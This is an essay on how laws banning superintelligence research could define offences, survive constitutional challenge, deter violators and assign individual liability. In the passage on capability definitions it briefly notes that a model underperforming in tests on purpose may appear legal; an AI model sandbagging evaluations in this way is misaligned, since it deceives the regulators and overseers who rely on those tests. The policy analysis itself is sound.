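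The draft requires governments to prevent banned research entirely and forbids them to assist it. The forms of assistance it names are funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, supplying controlled tools or chips, and facilitating collaboration. A state that turned this list into criminal law could prosecute a lecturer, a journal editor or a landlord. It would have to decide how much each must have known about the research to be guilty, because the draft does not specify a mental state.

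Article IX leaves each state to choose proportionate, deterrent penalties. It also requires the state's enforcement agency to stay in contact with researchers who work near the boundary and tell them which categories are restricted. The agency must set up a secure way for people to report restricted discoveries they make by accident. This is sensible because researchers often don't know what they will find. A statute would still need to protect people who report, because otherwise they would be confessing to an offence.

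### One training run under four definitions

Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 5,000 H100s running at half their peak speed for four weeks, using about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The laboratory has invented a training procedure three times as efficient as ordinary methods, so the model performs like one that took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train with those methods. Tests then show that the model can plan and run most of the laboratory's own AI experiments, though nobody has been hurt.

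A law could define the offence by its *outcome*, as criminal law does with manslaughter. Slabe proposes a corporate offence of this type for companies whose AI agents cause preventable harm. Our laboratory has committed no such offence. If its model later broke into a hospital's computers, a jury would have concrete facts to consider, and people disagree much less about whether the computers went down than about what a model might do in future. But nobody could be prosecuted until the harm had occurred. This objection is decisive for someone who fears extinction, because there could be no trial afterwards.

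Under a *capability* definition like the precursor list, the laboratory has probably broken the law, because its model automates AI research. This definition is the closest to what the sponsors worry about. It applies however the developer built the model, so using an efficient new procedure doesn't avoid the ban. But the laboratory learned what its model could do only after training it, when it had already developed and possessed a banned system. A capability rule also gives developers a reason to test badly, and a model that underperforms in a test, whether by accident or design, may look legal.

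Under a *compute* definition, the laboratory can check whether the run is legal before starting it. The run complies with the Sanders pause, since 6 × 10^24 is below 10^25, and it uses six times the draft treaty's limit. A court would not need expert testimony about the nature of intelligence. But the run also shows how a threshold can fail, because the new procedure produces a model that a 10^25 limit was presumably meant to stop. Lowering the limit to 10^24 would catch that model and many others that nobody is worried about.

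A *method* definition such as Article VIII would apply earlier still, when the researchers began work on the new procedure, months before the training run, if the agency had listed that kind of work. It would not cover a competitor who reached the same capability with familiar procedures and three times as many chips. It would also cover the most people, because a small team may be able to invent a procedure and test it at small scale on only a few chips.

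| Offence defined by | Does it catch this run? | When the laboratory can know | Harmless work it may catch | Dangerous work it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | No | After the harm | Very little | Everything before the first harm |
| Capability | Yes, if tests reveal the ability | After training | Useful models with a listed trait | Models that testers underestimate |
| Compute | No at 10^25 FLOP, yes at 10^24 | Before training | Large models with narrow skills | Efficient training; extra computation after training |
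| Method | Yes, if the procedure is on the list | Before the research starts | Academic work on efficiency | Known procedures on more chips |

The Sanders bill combines capability with compute, and the draft treaty combines compute with method. A combined definition misses less than any single one, but it also catches more harmless work. For a criminal offence, the compute limit has a strong advantage because a person can obey it on purpose. A capability test seems better suited to a decision that does not depend on blame, such as whether a regulator should order a company to stop using a model.

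Senator Josh Hawley's bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, defines its offences mainly by country. It would ban the import of AI technology from China and its export to China, and stop Americans from doing AI research there or with certain Chinese organisations. Violators would face the same penalties as for export-control violations, including the long prison terms. A researcher will usually know whether a partner is in China, so that part of the offence is clear. But the term "AI technology" is unclear, and read literally, the import ban could apply to a student who downloads a free Chinese model.

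### Fair notice

The US Constitution forbids the government to take away a person's liberty without due process of law, and courts have long held that a criminal statute that is too vague violates this rule. The classic test comes from *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), where the Supreme Court objected to a law so unclear that people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". People need to know what to avoid, and police and prosecutors should not be able to decide for themselves what counts as an offence.

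The vagueness doctrine allows considerable imprecision. Juries routinely decide whether a driver was reckless or a price-fixing agreement unreasonable. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that economic regulation can be somewhat less precise because businesses can study the rules and ask officials what they mean. It also said that requiring knowledge or intent can make up for some vagueness, and that criminal penalties call for more clarity than civil ones. A defendant whose own conduct clearly falls within a law generally can't challenge it as unclear when applied to others.

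The first definition of superintelligence does not specify whether "human" performance means that of an average adult, a trained professional or the best person alive. "Most domains or tasks" also requires a list of domains, and a drafter could change whether the same system meets the definition by splitting mathematics into ten entries or counting it as one. A system that outperformed every expert at everything would meet the definition on any reading, and its developer would probably fail if they challenged the law as too vague. The difficult cases are the less capable systems developed before that point, which are the ones prosecutors would see.

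The second definition is easier to understand, because everyone knows what destroying humanity means, but it is harder to prove that a system meets it. A jury would have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that a particular system could have destroyed humanity. Experts disagree about this even in general terms, so defence lawyers could easily find distinguished witnesses to testify that it could not.

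The phrase "could lead to" may be the weakest part of the bill. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and then guess how risky it was. The Court distinguished this from laws under which a jury judges the risk of what a defendant actually did. A jury deciding whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence would have a real system to examine, but it would have to predict the outcome of research that nobody has completed. The phrase does little harm if the six listed traits are the only ones that count. If they are only examples, a prosecutor could add a seventh after the fact, and a court might well refuse to allow it.

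Detailed regulations would make the offence clearer. Congress can let an agency fill in the details of a criminal prohibition, as it does with illegal drugs. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily add substances to the banned list. The new AI department could similarly publish tests and scores for each trait. The criminal ban would then be vaguest at the beginning, if it took effect before the department had written any regulations.

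The draft treaty's list comes from an international agency, so a US agency would probably also have to adopt each classification before anyone could go to prison for ignoring it. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat later decisions by the members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as law that American courts could enforce.

### Research, publication and code

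Training a model is mainly conduct, which the government can usually restrict for reasons unrelated to expression. Publishing and teaching are speech, which the First Amendment protects, and the draft treaty lists both as banned forms of help. Laboratory research falls somewhere between conduct and speech, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects scientific experiments.

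The closest precedent for a ban on publishing dangerous research is a court case about the hydrogen bomb. In March 1979 the US government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine, from printing an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how the weapon works. Morland had pieced the design together from public material and interviews, without access to classified documents. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which it read as making information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone works it out.

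Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage a constitutional right, but that if he wrongly let it publish and a thermonuclear war followed, "our right to life is extinguished and the right to publish becomes moot". He also held that the Act was clear enough as it applied to the article. In September a Madison newspaper published a letter with similar information from another amateur researcher. The government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled, and the magazine printed the article.

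Supporters of an AI research ban could use Warren's reasoning almost unchanged, because they also believe that one mistake could kill everyone. But *United States v. The Progressive* is a weak authority. It was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and no higher court reviewed it. The facts also favoured the government more than they would with AI. Hydrogen bombs existed and nobody doubted what they could do, whereas the danger of superintelligence is disputed. The government had developed the bomb itself and kept the design secret, but companies and universities have published much of what is known about training AI. Warren also restrained only one article, while a ban on AI research would restrict a whole field of applied mathematics.

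Software raises the further question of whether code is speech, which Daniel Bernstein took to court in the 1990s. He had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, and the State Department classed it as a munition that needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a trial judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. An appeals court panel agreed in 1999 by two votes to one. It held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no right to prompt review by a judge.

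The appeals court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, so the panel's ruling is not binding. The government loosened its encryption rules before the rehearing took place. Other appeals courts have accepted the ruling's main idea with a qualification. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York treated code as speech but let a judge forbid a website to post a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

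A researcher who published the source code for a new training procedure would have a serious First Amendment defence, and one who published a paper explaining the idea would have a stronger one. The weights of a trained model, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, are a harder case. No one can read them as an argument or an explanation, so a court might see them as closer to a machine than to a text. A system that required approval before publication would need clear standards, deadlines and quick access to a judge to avoid the faults the *Bernstein* panel identified.

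The government's best precedent for banning help is probably *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a law against giving "material support" to foreign terrorist organisations, even when the support was training in resolving disputes peacefully under international law. The Court found the words "training" and "expert advice or assistance" clear enough as applied to what the plaintiffs wanted to do. A ban on coaching a covert AI project could perhaps survive on similar grounds. But the law applied only to help given to foreign groups that the government had publicly designated, and the Court stressed that independent advocacy remained legal. The ruling therefore gives much less support for punishing someone who lectures undergraduates on optimisers.

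Signing a treaty would not remove these limits. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that an international agreement could free Congress from the Constitution's restraints. The United States could join the draft treaty but exclude duties that would violate free speech, as it has done with other treaties. Other members would then have stricter rules on publication than the United States, which has some of the leading laboratories.

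### Opponents, and the case for a narrower rule

Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would outlaw systems for what they could do, before they had done any harm. Criminal law already punishes some conduct that harms no one, such as possessing a bomb or driving drunk. Lawmakers know from long experience how often those acts lead to injury, but they would be relying on a forecast if they banned AI traits. That doesn't make the ban illegitimate, but it is a reason for more precise wording and a stricter mental-state requirement than the bill appears to have.

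Other opponents object to any American ban, however well drafted. President Trump has described AI as a race with China and told the UN General Assembly that he opposes a "globalist scheme to control" it. Casar acknowledged to reporters that people in the tech industry and elsewhere dislike a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department toward one, but the pause would take effect whether or not they reached it. Casar answers those who prefer voluntary commitments by saying that companies setting their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry".

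Some people who share the sponsors' fears want less than the proposed bans, and their ideas would not require anyone to define superintelligence for a jury. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". He has separately called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. Representative Ro Khanna has asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes that Congress begin with a special committee on automated AI research.

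Casar has also begun to discuss a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In November he posted "Ban RSI". He told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on RSI alone would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican support. When asked how the ban would work, he referred back to S. 5493, which, according to Reason, uses the term once and does not define it.

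A skinny bill would drop the traits that fit almost any chatbot, but it would have to say where ordinary use of AI in research ends. Engineers already use AI to write code and run experiments, and banning all of that would come close to banning modern software development. The bill could draw the line at human approval, making it an offence for a company to let an AI system start training its successor unless a named person had reviewed and authorised the run. Engineers could understand that rule before they acted, and investigators could check for a signed authorisation. But a company could comply by having someone approve every run without reading the plans.

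## How severe must a penalty be to deter?

A ban can define its offence clearly and still fail because people gain more by breaking it than by complying. Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) gave economists their standard way of working out when this happens. Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view, criminals differ from other people in their costs and benefits, not in their psychology.

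### Becker's condition

Suppose a company is worth W and would gain G by breaking a rule. With probability p the state punishes it, and the penalty costs it F. If the company escapes, it ends up with W + G, and if it doesn't, it ends up with W + G − F. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives the average result of a breach:

p(W + G − F) + (1 − p)(W + G) = W + G − pF

An obedient company keeps W. Breaking the rule is therefore the worse choice when

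pF > G

To deter a breach, the expected penalty has to exceed the gain. The probability p is the chance that the company pays, which requires inspectors to find the breach, a court to accept the evidence, and somebody to collect the money. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, p is about 51%.

This version assumes that the company cares only about average outcomes. Becker's own version uses utility instead of money, so it also covers people who dislike or enjoy risk, and it includes psychological rewards in the gain.

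Suppose a company expects to gain $5 billion from a banned training run, which would bring its net worth to $60 billion.

| Probability of punishment | Fine must exceed | Share of what the company owns | Expected penalty if the state takes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10 billion | 17% | $30 billion |
| 5% | $100 billion | 167% | $3 billion |
| 1% | $500 billion | 833% | $0.6 billion |

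The company could pay a fine large enough to deter it if the probability of punishment were 50%, but not if it were 5%. At 5%, the run would be profitable on average even if the state confiscated the whole company after every conviction. No fine can deter this company if the probability is below 5/60, or about 8%. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with OpenAI's 2025 revenue is about $390 million, which would not outweigh the gain even if punishment were certain.

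The condition for deterrence does not depend on the harm a violation would cause. Becker points out that a state that only wants to deter should make punishment almost certain and set it above the offender's gain, while a state that wants the punishment to fit the crime should set it equal to the harm. Supporters of a superintelligence ban want no violations at all, so they need to estimate the gain but do not have to put a monetary value on human extinction. But the company knows the likely gain much better than the regulator does.

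Wrongful punishment also weakens deterrence, because a company that might be punished even if it obeys has less to lose by breaking the rule. If an obedient company has a probability e of paying the penalty by mistake, it pays eF on average, and the condition becomes (p − e)F > G. With p at 5% and e at 1%, the fine in the example has to exceed $125 billion instead of $100 billion. This is a practical reason, apart from fairness, to define offences precisely.

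Catching offenders is expensive, while a fine costs society very little because it only transfers money. Becker showed that if offenders care only about the expected penalty, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few very severely. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with a low chance of capture. But he also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when a sentence seems excessive, in which case raising the penalty (F) lowers the chance of conviction (p).

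### When the offender cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it cannot pay what it owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. In another of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and might also spend too little on running it safely.

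Shavell's model is about accidents, but the limit on what an offender can lose applies equally to deliberate breaches. In the model, a party with very few assets takes no care under either strict liability or a negligence rule, which excuses anyone who took proper care. The negligence rule does help with some parties that have more to lose, though still less than the harm they could cause. They would take too little care under strict liability but proper care under a negligence rule, because doing so frees them from liability entirely instead of only making an accident less likely. For an AI laboratory with moderate assets, a rule that excuses careful developers could therefore produce more care than one that punishes every breach.

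Companies can also make themselves judgment proof. In 1990, when Congress was about to remove the effective dollar limits on liability for oil spills, shippers and oil owners began rearranging their businesses to reduce what they could lose. An AI developer could do the same by renting chips through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing.

One remedy is compulsory insurance, which makes a company pay for the risk in advance through its premiums. Shavell finds that this works if insurers can see how careful the company is. If they can't, the company may take less care than it would without insurance. Compulsory insurance would probably help more with escaped agents and other accidents than with covert training, since an insurer can hardly price a project it doesn't know about. A law could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets, but that would also exclude small laboratories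 that could pay for the average harm they cause but not for the worst case.

Prison can punish people who have no money to pay a fine. Becker converts a prison sentence into a sum of money by adding lost earnings to the value a person puts on freedom, so the same sentence is a larger penalty for a highly paid researcher than for most people. The people whose help a company needs also receive only a small part of its gain. Suppose an engineer would get a $1 million bonus for working on a banned training run. If the chance of punishment is 5%, the penalty must be equivalent to a loss of more than $20 million to deter her. Almost no engineer could pay a fine that large, but many people would refuse $20 million if accepting it meant ten years in prison.

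The legal economists Polinsky and Shavell conclude that a state should raise fines as high as is feasible before adding prison. A prison sentence costs the state money and takes away the offender's working years, while a fine does neither. Their result supports prison for AI offences mainly when detection is so unlikely that even the largest feasible fine would not deter.

Licences avoid the problem differently, by requiring a developer to satisfy a regulator before it starts. Their effectiveness doesn't depend on the developer's wealth, but it is limited by what the regulator knows, as Shavell says of safety regulation generally. Licences also make some cases easier to prove. If operating a large cluster without a licence is an offence, a prosecutor doesn't have to show what the cluster was for. But a covert project will not apply for a licence, so the authorities still have to find it.

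Punishing preparatory steps lowers the penalty needed to deter. A covert project may have to buy chips, conceal a building, draw power, recruit staff and run trial experiments before the main run. Suppose there are ten such steps, each illegal, and the authorities have a 5% chance of noticing each one. The chance that they notice at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. In the $5 billion example, the fine required falls from $100 billion to about $12.5 billion, which the company could pay. This calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that the ten chances are independent. A team that hides its chips well will probably hide its electricity use well too.

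### Is certainty worth more than severity?

In Becker's condition, doubling the probability of punishment has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Research on ordinary crime suggests that real offenders respond more to the probability. Tyler's overview of this research (2025) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. In *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice calls the certainty of being caught a "vastly more powerful" deterrent than the punishment.

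Both conclusions draw substantially on work by Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University who published a major review of the evidence in 2013. His later chapter in *Deterrence* restates the review's main finding and describes the studies he considers most convincing. He distrusts much of the older work, which compared crime rates and punishments across US states, because crime also affects punishment.

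In one of the better studies of severity, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok examined California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious felony could bring 25 years or more in prison. They compared people with two qualifying convictions to people who had been tried for a second qualifying felony but convicted of a lesser offense. The two groups were similar in age, race and time already served. Arrest rates were about 20% lower in the group that faced a third strike, so the threat did deter crime. But the extra years in prison probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have.

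Other increases in severity did even less. In Richmond, Virginia, Project Exile sent felons who committed gun crimes to federal court, where sentences were much longer. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig compared adult homicide arrests with juvenile ones, and Richmond with cities that had similar past trends. They found no apparent effect. David Lee and Justin McCrary used Florida crime records to test whether offending drops at 18, when young people start to face adult courts. The drop was too small to distinguish from zero. Randi Hjalmarsson used a national survey to study the same change. Young men who became old enough for adult court raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points, but Hjalmarsson found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

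Nagin finds stronger evidence that certainty deters. In a randomised experiment, Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd roughly doubled police patrols at some high-crime places and left patrols at others unchanged. Crime calls to the police fell by 6% to 13%. Of nine evaluations of similar policing, seven found significant reductions, and offenders did not seem to have moved nearby instead. Weisburd and two colleagues also ran a randomised trial with people who had not paid court fines. The imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay.

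The fines trial shows that penalties do matter. People paid because they expected something unpleasant to happen if they didn't. Nagin thinks severity has diminishing returns, so the first months of a sentence deter much more than the same number of months added to a long one. He also suggests that arrest itself can damage a person's job and relationships, whatever the sentence. These explanations are more plausible than the one Becker's model requires, that offenders who respond more to certainty than to severity must enjoy taking risks.

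If Nagin is right, introducing a short prison term for illegal AI development could deter people a great deal, particularly those with well-paid careers to lose, but raising the maximum from 10 years to 20 may add fairly little.

Nagin also thinks police deter crime mostly by being present, which stops people from trying, rather than by catching offenders afterwards. Quicker responses and better investigations have not clearly increased the chance of arrest. For AI, this would favour an inspector or a meter inside a data centre over a larger team of investigators who arrive after the model is finished.

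### Companies are not car thieves

In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Nagin recounts that street robbery rose sharply, while fraud changed much less. Visible patrols had deterred robbers, but fraud investigations start with documents and complaints. Covert AI training is closer to fraud, since it happens indoors and no victim calls the police. A regulator can therefore learn little from research on police patrols about how many inspectors it needs.

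The direct evidence on companies is weak. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) found 265 eligible studies of how laws, inspections and punishments affect offending by companies and their managers. Nearly half of the results it used concerned environmental offences. It calculated 25 average effects for different kinds of treatment and study. Of these, 16 pointed towards deterrence and only four were statistically significant. Two of the four were for regulatory policy, which includes inspections, and the other two were for combinations of measures, so none was for punishment alone.

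Even the significant effects were mostly small. Combinations of measures had a correlation of about 0.1 with lower offending, accounting for roughly 1% of the variation. For regulatory policy at company level, eight studies that compared groups of companies showed a large benefit, while 18 that used correlations leaned slightly the other way. Studies with more rigorous designs tended to find less deterrence. *What works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up based on 58 studies, found that regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, though not consistently.

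Simpson and colleagues call their findings inconclusive, which seems right. Researchers mostly see the offences that regulators discover, so stricter enforcement can make recorded crime rise while actual crime falls. The penalties in these studies may also have been too weak to test Becker's condition properly. Simpson and colleagues note that corporate offenders are usually unlikely to be caught, and that fines are often smaller than the harm done.

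A well-advised company probably fits Becker's model better than a teenager who steals cars, because its lawyers know the maximum fine and it can estimate the chance of paying it. The size of a fine should therefore matter more to a company than the length of a sentence does to most street offenders. But advisers can also help a company avoid punishment by moving work abroad or keeping plans out of writing, and a larger fine gives it more reason to do so.

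Companies don't always calculate whether breaking a rule is worth the risk, either. Simpson and colleagues repeat an old comparison of a corporation to an elephant that plods along without noticing its riders, and suggest that individual managers may be more sensitive to a regulator's disapproval. The findings on street crime seem to apply best to these managers, who can be arrested and whose careers depend on their reputations. There is no good evidence that a moderate but certain fine deters a company better than a huge but unlikely one, although a huge fine soon reaches the limit of what the company can pay.

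### Giving offenders a reason to stop

Suppose a laboratory discovers three weeks into a training run that it has crossed a legal limit. Finishing would take another 60 days and bring in another $2 billion. If the first day over the limit already carries the maximum penalty, the laboratory saves nothing by stopping. The principle it illustrates is called marginal deterrence: each further step in an offence should raise the expected penalty by more than it raises the gain. If the smaller breach has gain G₁, penalty F₁ and probability of punishment p₁, and the larger one has G₂, F₂ and p₂, the condition is

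p₂F₂ − p₁F₁ > G₂ − G₁

If the probability of punishment is 5% either way, the fine for finishing must be more than $40 billion higher than the fine for stopping. Daily penalties are one way to make the fine grow, but the $1 million a day in the Senate bill for an evaluation programme would add only $60 million over the 60 days. A longer run may also be easier to detect, which would give the laboratory some reason to stop even if the penalty stayed the same.

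A legislature that fears extinction will be tempted to set the maximum penalty for every step towards superintelligence. That would leave nothing extra for the most dangerous steps, and would give someone who had made a minor mistake a strong reason to hide it. A graded scale might look like this:

| Breach | Penalty for the company | Penalty for the people responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Late report, through an oversight | Small fine that grows daily | None |
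| Knowingly false report | Fine based on turnover | Personal fine and a temporary ban from AI work |
| Undeclared cluster, with no banned training | Loss of the hardware and the licence | Longer ban, and up to a year in prison for knowing violations |
| Reckless crossing of a training limit | Fine of several times the expected gain | Up to 3 years in prison |
| Deliberate banned run, abandoned before completion | Larger fine and court supervision | Up to 6 years |
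| Deliberate banned run, completed or continued after an order to stop | Dissolution | Up to 20 years |

The exact penalties matter less than the differences between them. The largest difference is between the penalty for abandoning a banned run and the penalty for completing it, because changing someone's mind matters most while the run is under way. Reducing the penalty for people who confess would widen that difference.

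Graded penalties deter fewer people from taking early steps, because the penalties for those steps are low. A state can make up for this by trying harder to detect early steps, which Nagin's evidence suggests deters people better than harsher penalties do. If courts regularly imposed the Sanders bill's 20-year maximum for preparatory acts, they would have little room to punish people more severely for finishing a system.

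### An offender who expects to rule the world, or save it

Some people may want superintelligence so much that no ordinary penalty would deter them. One reader commenting on a post by MIRI's Technical Governance Team about covert projects asked how an international ban could stop a Latin American drug cartel that hoped to gain a decisive advantage over governments. A researcher might also break the law because she believes that a dangerous rival is close to success and that only her own team can build a safe system first. Becker's model counts psychological rewards, so it covers her too, but the gain may be so large that no penalty outweighs it.

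Success would also put these offenders beyond punishment. Suppose a project has a probability s of working if nobody stops it, and its leader values success at V. The authorities stop it in time with probability q, and then impose a penalty F. If they don't stop it, the leader never pays. Leaving aside the project's running costs, the leader has no reason to go ahead when

qF > (1 − q)sV

Suppose success is worth $10 trillion to the project's leader (V) and the project has a 10% chance of working if it isn't stopped (s). If the authorities have a 50% chance of stopping it (q), the penalty has to be as bad for the leader as losing more than $1 trillion, which is absurd. If q is 99%, the figure falls to about $10 billion. It falls by almost the same amount if q stays at 50% and s drops from 10% to 0.1%. Ten billion dollars is still far too high for a fine on a person, but the entire reduction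 comes from making success less likely.

Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens someone with a penalty, from deterrence by denial, which convinces them that the attempt won't work. MIRI's post applies this distinction to covert superintelligence projects and relies on both kinds of deterrence. The draft treaty's controls on chips and research would deny a project what it needs. If the project went ahead anyway, diplomacy, sanctions and finally the destruction of its equipment would follow. On the question about cartels, MIRI relies mainly on denial. Governments would try to keep chips from them, few people know how to build frontier models, and social pressure would discourage most of those people from joining. MIRI concedes that the problem is "non-trivial".

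Denial can deter someone who is indifferent to prison, since even a fanatic has little reason to spend years on a project that will fail. But he has to believe it will fail, and people who think they can save the world may overestimate their chances. Punishment can still deter the people a fanatic needs, because his engineers and suppliers may have ordinary motives, and ten years in prison could be enough to keep them away. Reliable enforcement against everyone else would also weaken the case for a supposedly safe project, because a researcher who fears a dangerous rival has less reason to break the law if she believes the rival can't build anything either.

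Extinction is the extreme case of the judgment-proof problem, since there could be no trial afterwards. A developer whose system might kill everyone presumably doesn't want to die, so if she goes ahead, she thinks the danger is small or the alternative is worse. The law can influence her only by punishing what she does before any catastrophe, or by stopping her.

Stopping a violator requires speed. California sued OpenAI about four months after the Hugging Face break-in, which is not slow for a complicated case, but a four-week training run would have finished long before then. An enforcement agency would need the power to cut off electricity or seize chips within days, on much weaker evidence than a conviction requires. The agency would sometimes be wrong, and a mistaken shutdown could cost an innocent company tens of millions of dollars. Prompt review by a judge and compensation for mistakes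 would make this power easier to accept without forcing the agency to wait until the run was over.

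## Which individuals would be liable?

A large training run needs many people, and most of them see only part of it. Suppose a law makes it a crime to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP without a permit, and an American company decides to break it. The company rents 4,000 H100s in each of two data centres and tells both owners that it is simulating the weather. The chips at the two sites exchange results to train one model. After 40 days at half their peak speed, they have performed about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, though neither site has passed the limit alone.

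The chief executive approved the plan, and the research lead designed and started the run. An engineer wrote the software that kept the two halves synchronised. A contractor supplied cleaned text, and a technician at one of the data centres replaced broken chips. An academic with no link to the company had published the method it used for training across distant sites.

### Three routes to a conviction

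Someone is *directly* liable if they commit the forbidden act themselves, with the mental state the law requires. *Accessory* liability covers people who help with the act or order it, and US federal law punishes them as if they had committed it. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), which involved a shooting at a drug deal, the Supreme Court held that a helper is liable only if they take an active step, intend the crime to succeed, and know what it involves early enough to walk away.

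*Conspiracy* is an agreement to commit a crime. Under the general federal statute, at least one member must also take a step towards the crime, but members can be convicted even if the training run never started. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Under *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), a conspirator is also guilty of foreseeable crimes that other members commit to further the plan, so someone who joined the plan can receive the full sentence for the training run.

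If the law punishes only knowing violations, prosecutors would have to prove roughly the following:

| Person | Direct liability | Accessory liability | Conspiracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | She took part in the training herself (unlikely) | She ordered the run, knowing that it would break the limit and had no permit | She agreed to the run with at least one other person |
| Research lead | He started the run and knew the combined total | Rarely needed | He agreed to the plan |
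| Engineer | Her work counts as training the model, and she knew the total | She wrote the software to help a run she knew was illegal | She joined the plan, which takes more than being on the payroll |
| Data contractor | Supplying text counts as training (doubtful) | He knew about the run and meant to help it | He shared the company's aim |
| Technician | Replacing chips counts as training (doubtful) | He knew what the chips were doing and meant to help | He agreed to help, for example by misleading inspectors |
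| Academic | No case on these facts | She helped this particular project, knowing what it was | She was in contact with the project and shared its aim |

Courts have dealt with suppliers like the contractor before. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court cleared people whose sugar, yeast and cans had ended up with illegal distillers, because selling the goods did not make them members of the distillers' conspiracy. Three years later, in *Direct Sales v. United States*, it upheld the conviction of a drug company that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could need. Training text is closer to sugar than to morphine, because it has many lawful uses. A contractor who agreed to invoice a fictitious weather company would face a much greater risk of conviction.

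The engineer's best defence is that she thought the company had a permit. This should work against a charge of knowing violation if the jury believes her. It would fail if she suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it, for instance by asking colleagues to leave her off messages that gave the compute total.

Changing the required mental state from knowledge to recklessness mainly affects direct liability. The engineer might then be guilty if she noticed the traffic between the sites, realised there was a serious risk that the run was illegal, and carried on. Helpers and conspirators would still have to intend the crime, so the contractor, the technician and the academic would be about as hard to convict as before.

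That protection disappears if the law defines the offence so broadly that helpers count as direct offenders. S. 5493 might do so, since it punishes reckless possession as well as reckless development. If "developing" includes preparing data, a prosecutor could convict the contractor by showing that he ignored an obvious risk. The prosecutor could similarly argue that the technician recklessly "possessed" a model stored on machines he looks after. A law could reasonably punish recklessness in people who control a training run and require proof of knowledge to convict anyone else.

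The academic faces the least risk of liability, unless the law also bans publishing. Her risk would rise if the research lead asked her to fix a fault in the method and told her what it was for.

### Managers who didn't know

If the research lead hid the run from the chief executive, none of the three routes would lead to the chief executive's conviction, because she didn't start the run, order it or agree to it. US food and drug law has a fourth route, the *responsible corporate officer doctrine*, under which a manager commits a misdemeanour (a minor crime) by failing to prevent a violation that she had the authority to prevent.

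The doctrine began with *United States v. Dotterweich*, which concerned the president of Buffalo Pharmacal, a company that bought drugs and repacked them under its own label. A jury convicted him of shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs but could not agree about the company. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter (1943) wrote that the law placed the risk on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". He reasoned that a company can act only through people, and that if the law punished companies alone, some would treat the penalty as a "license fee for the conduct of an illegitimate business". He refused to define who counts as responsible and left that to juries. The dissenters replied that guilt is personal and that nobody had shown the president knew about the shipments.

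In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court explained what such a manager has to do. John Park ran Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him in 1970 about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 it found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse, and some of the food there was still contaminated the following March. Park said he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates. A jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

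The Court upheld the conviction and said that managers must correct violations and, above all, set up measures to prevent them. But the law does not require what is "objectively impossible". If a manager offers evidence that she was powerless, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that she was not. The Court doubted that this would have helped Park, because even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still have been able to do something about filth in 16 warehouses.

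Jack and Peter DeCoster went to prison after eggs from Quality Egg, the Iowa producer they ran, caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010 that made an estimated 56,000 people ill. Both pleaded guilty to misdemeanours, and the government accepted that nobody at the company had known the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge gave each of them three months in prison and a $100,000 fine, finding that they had ignored positive tests from their barns and that employees had bribed an inspector. A divided appeals court upheld the sentences in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), in an opinion by Judge Diana Murphy.

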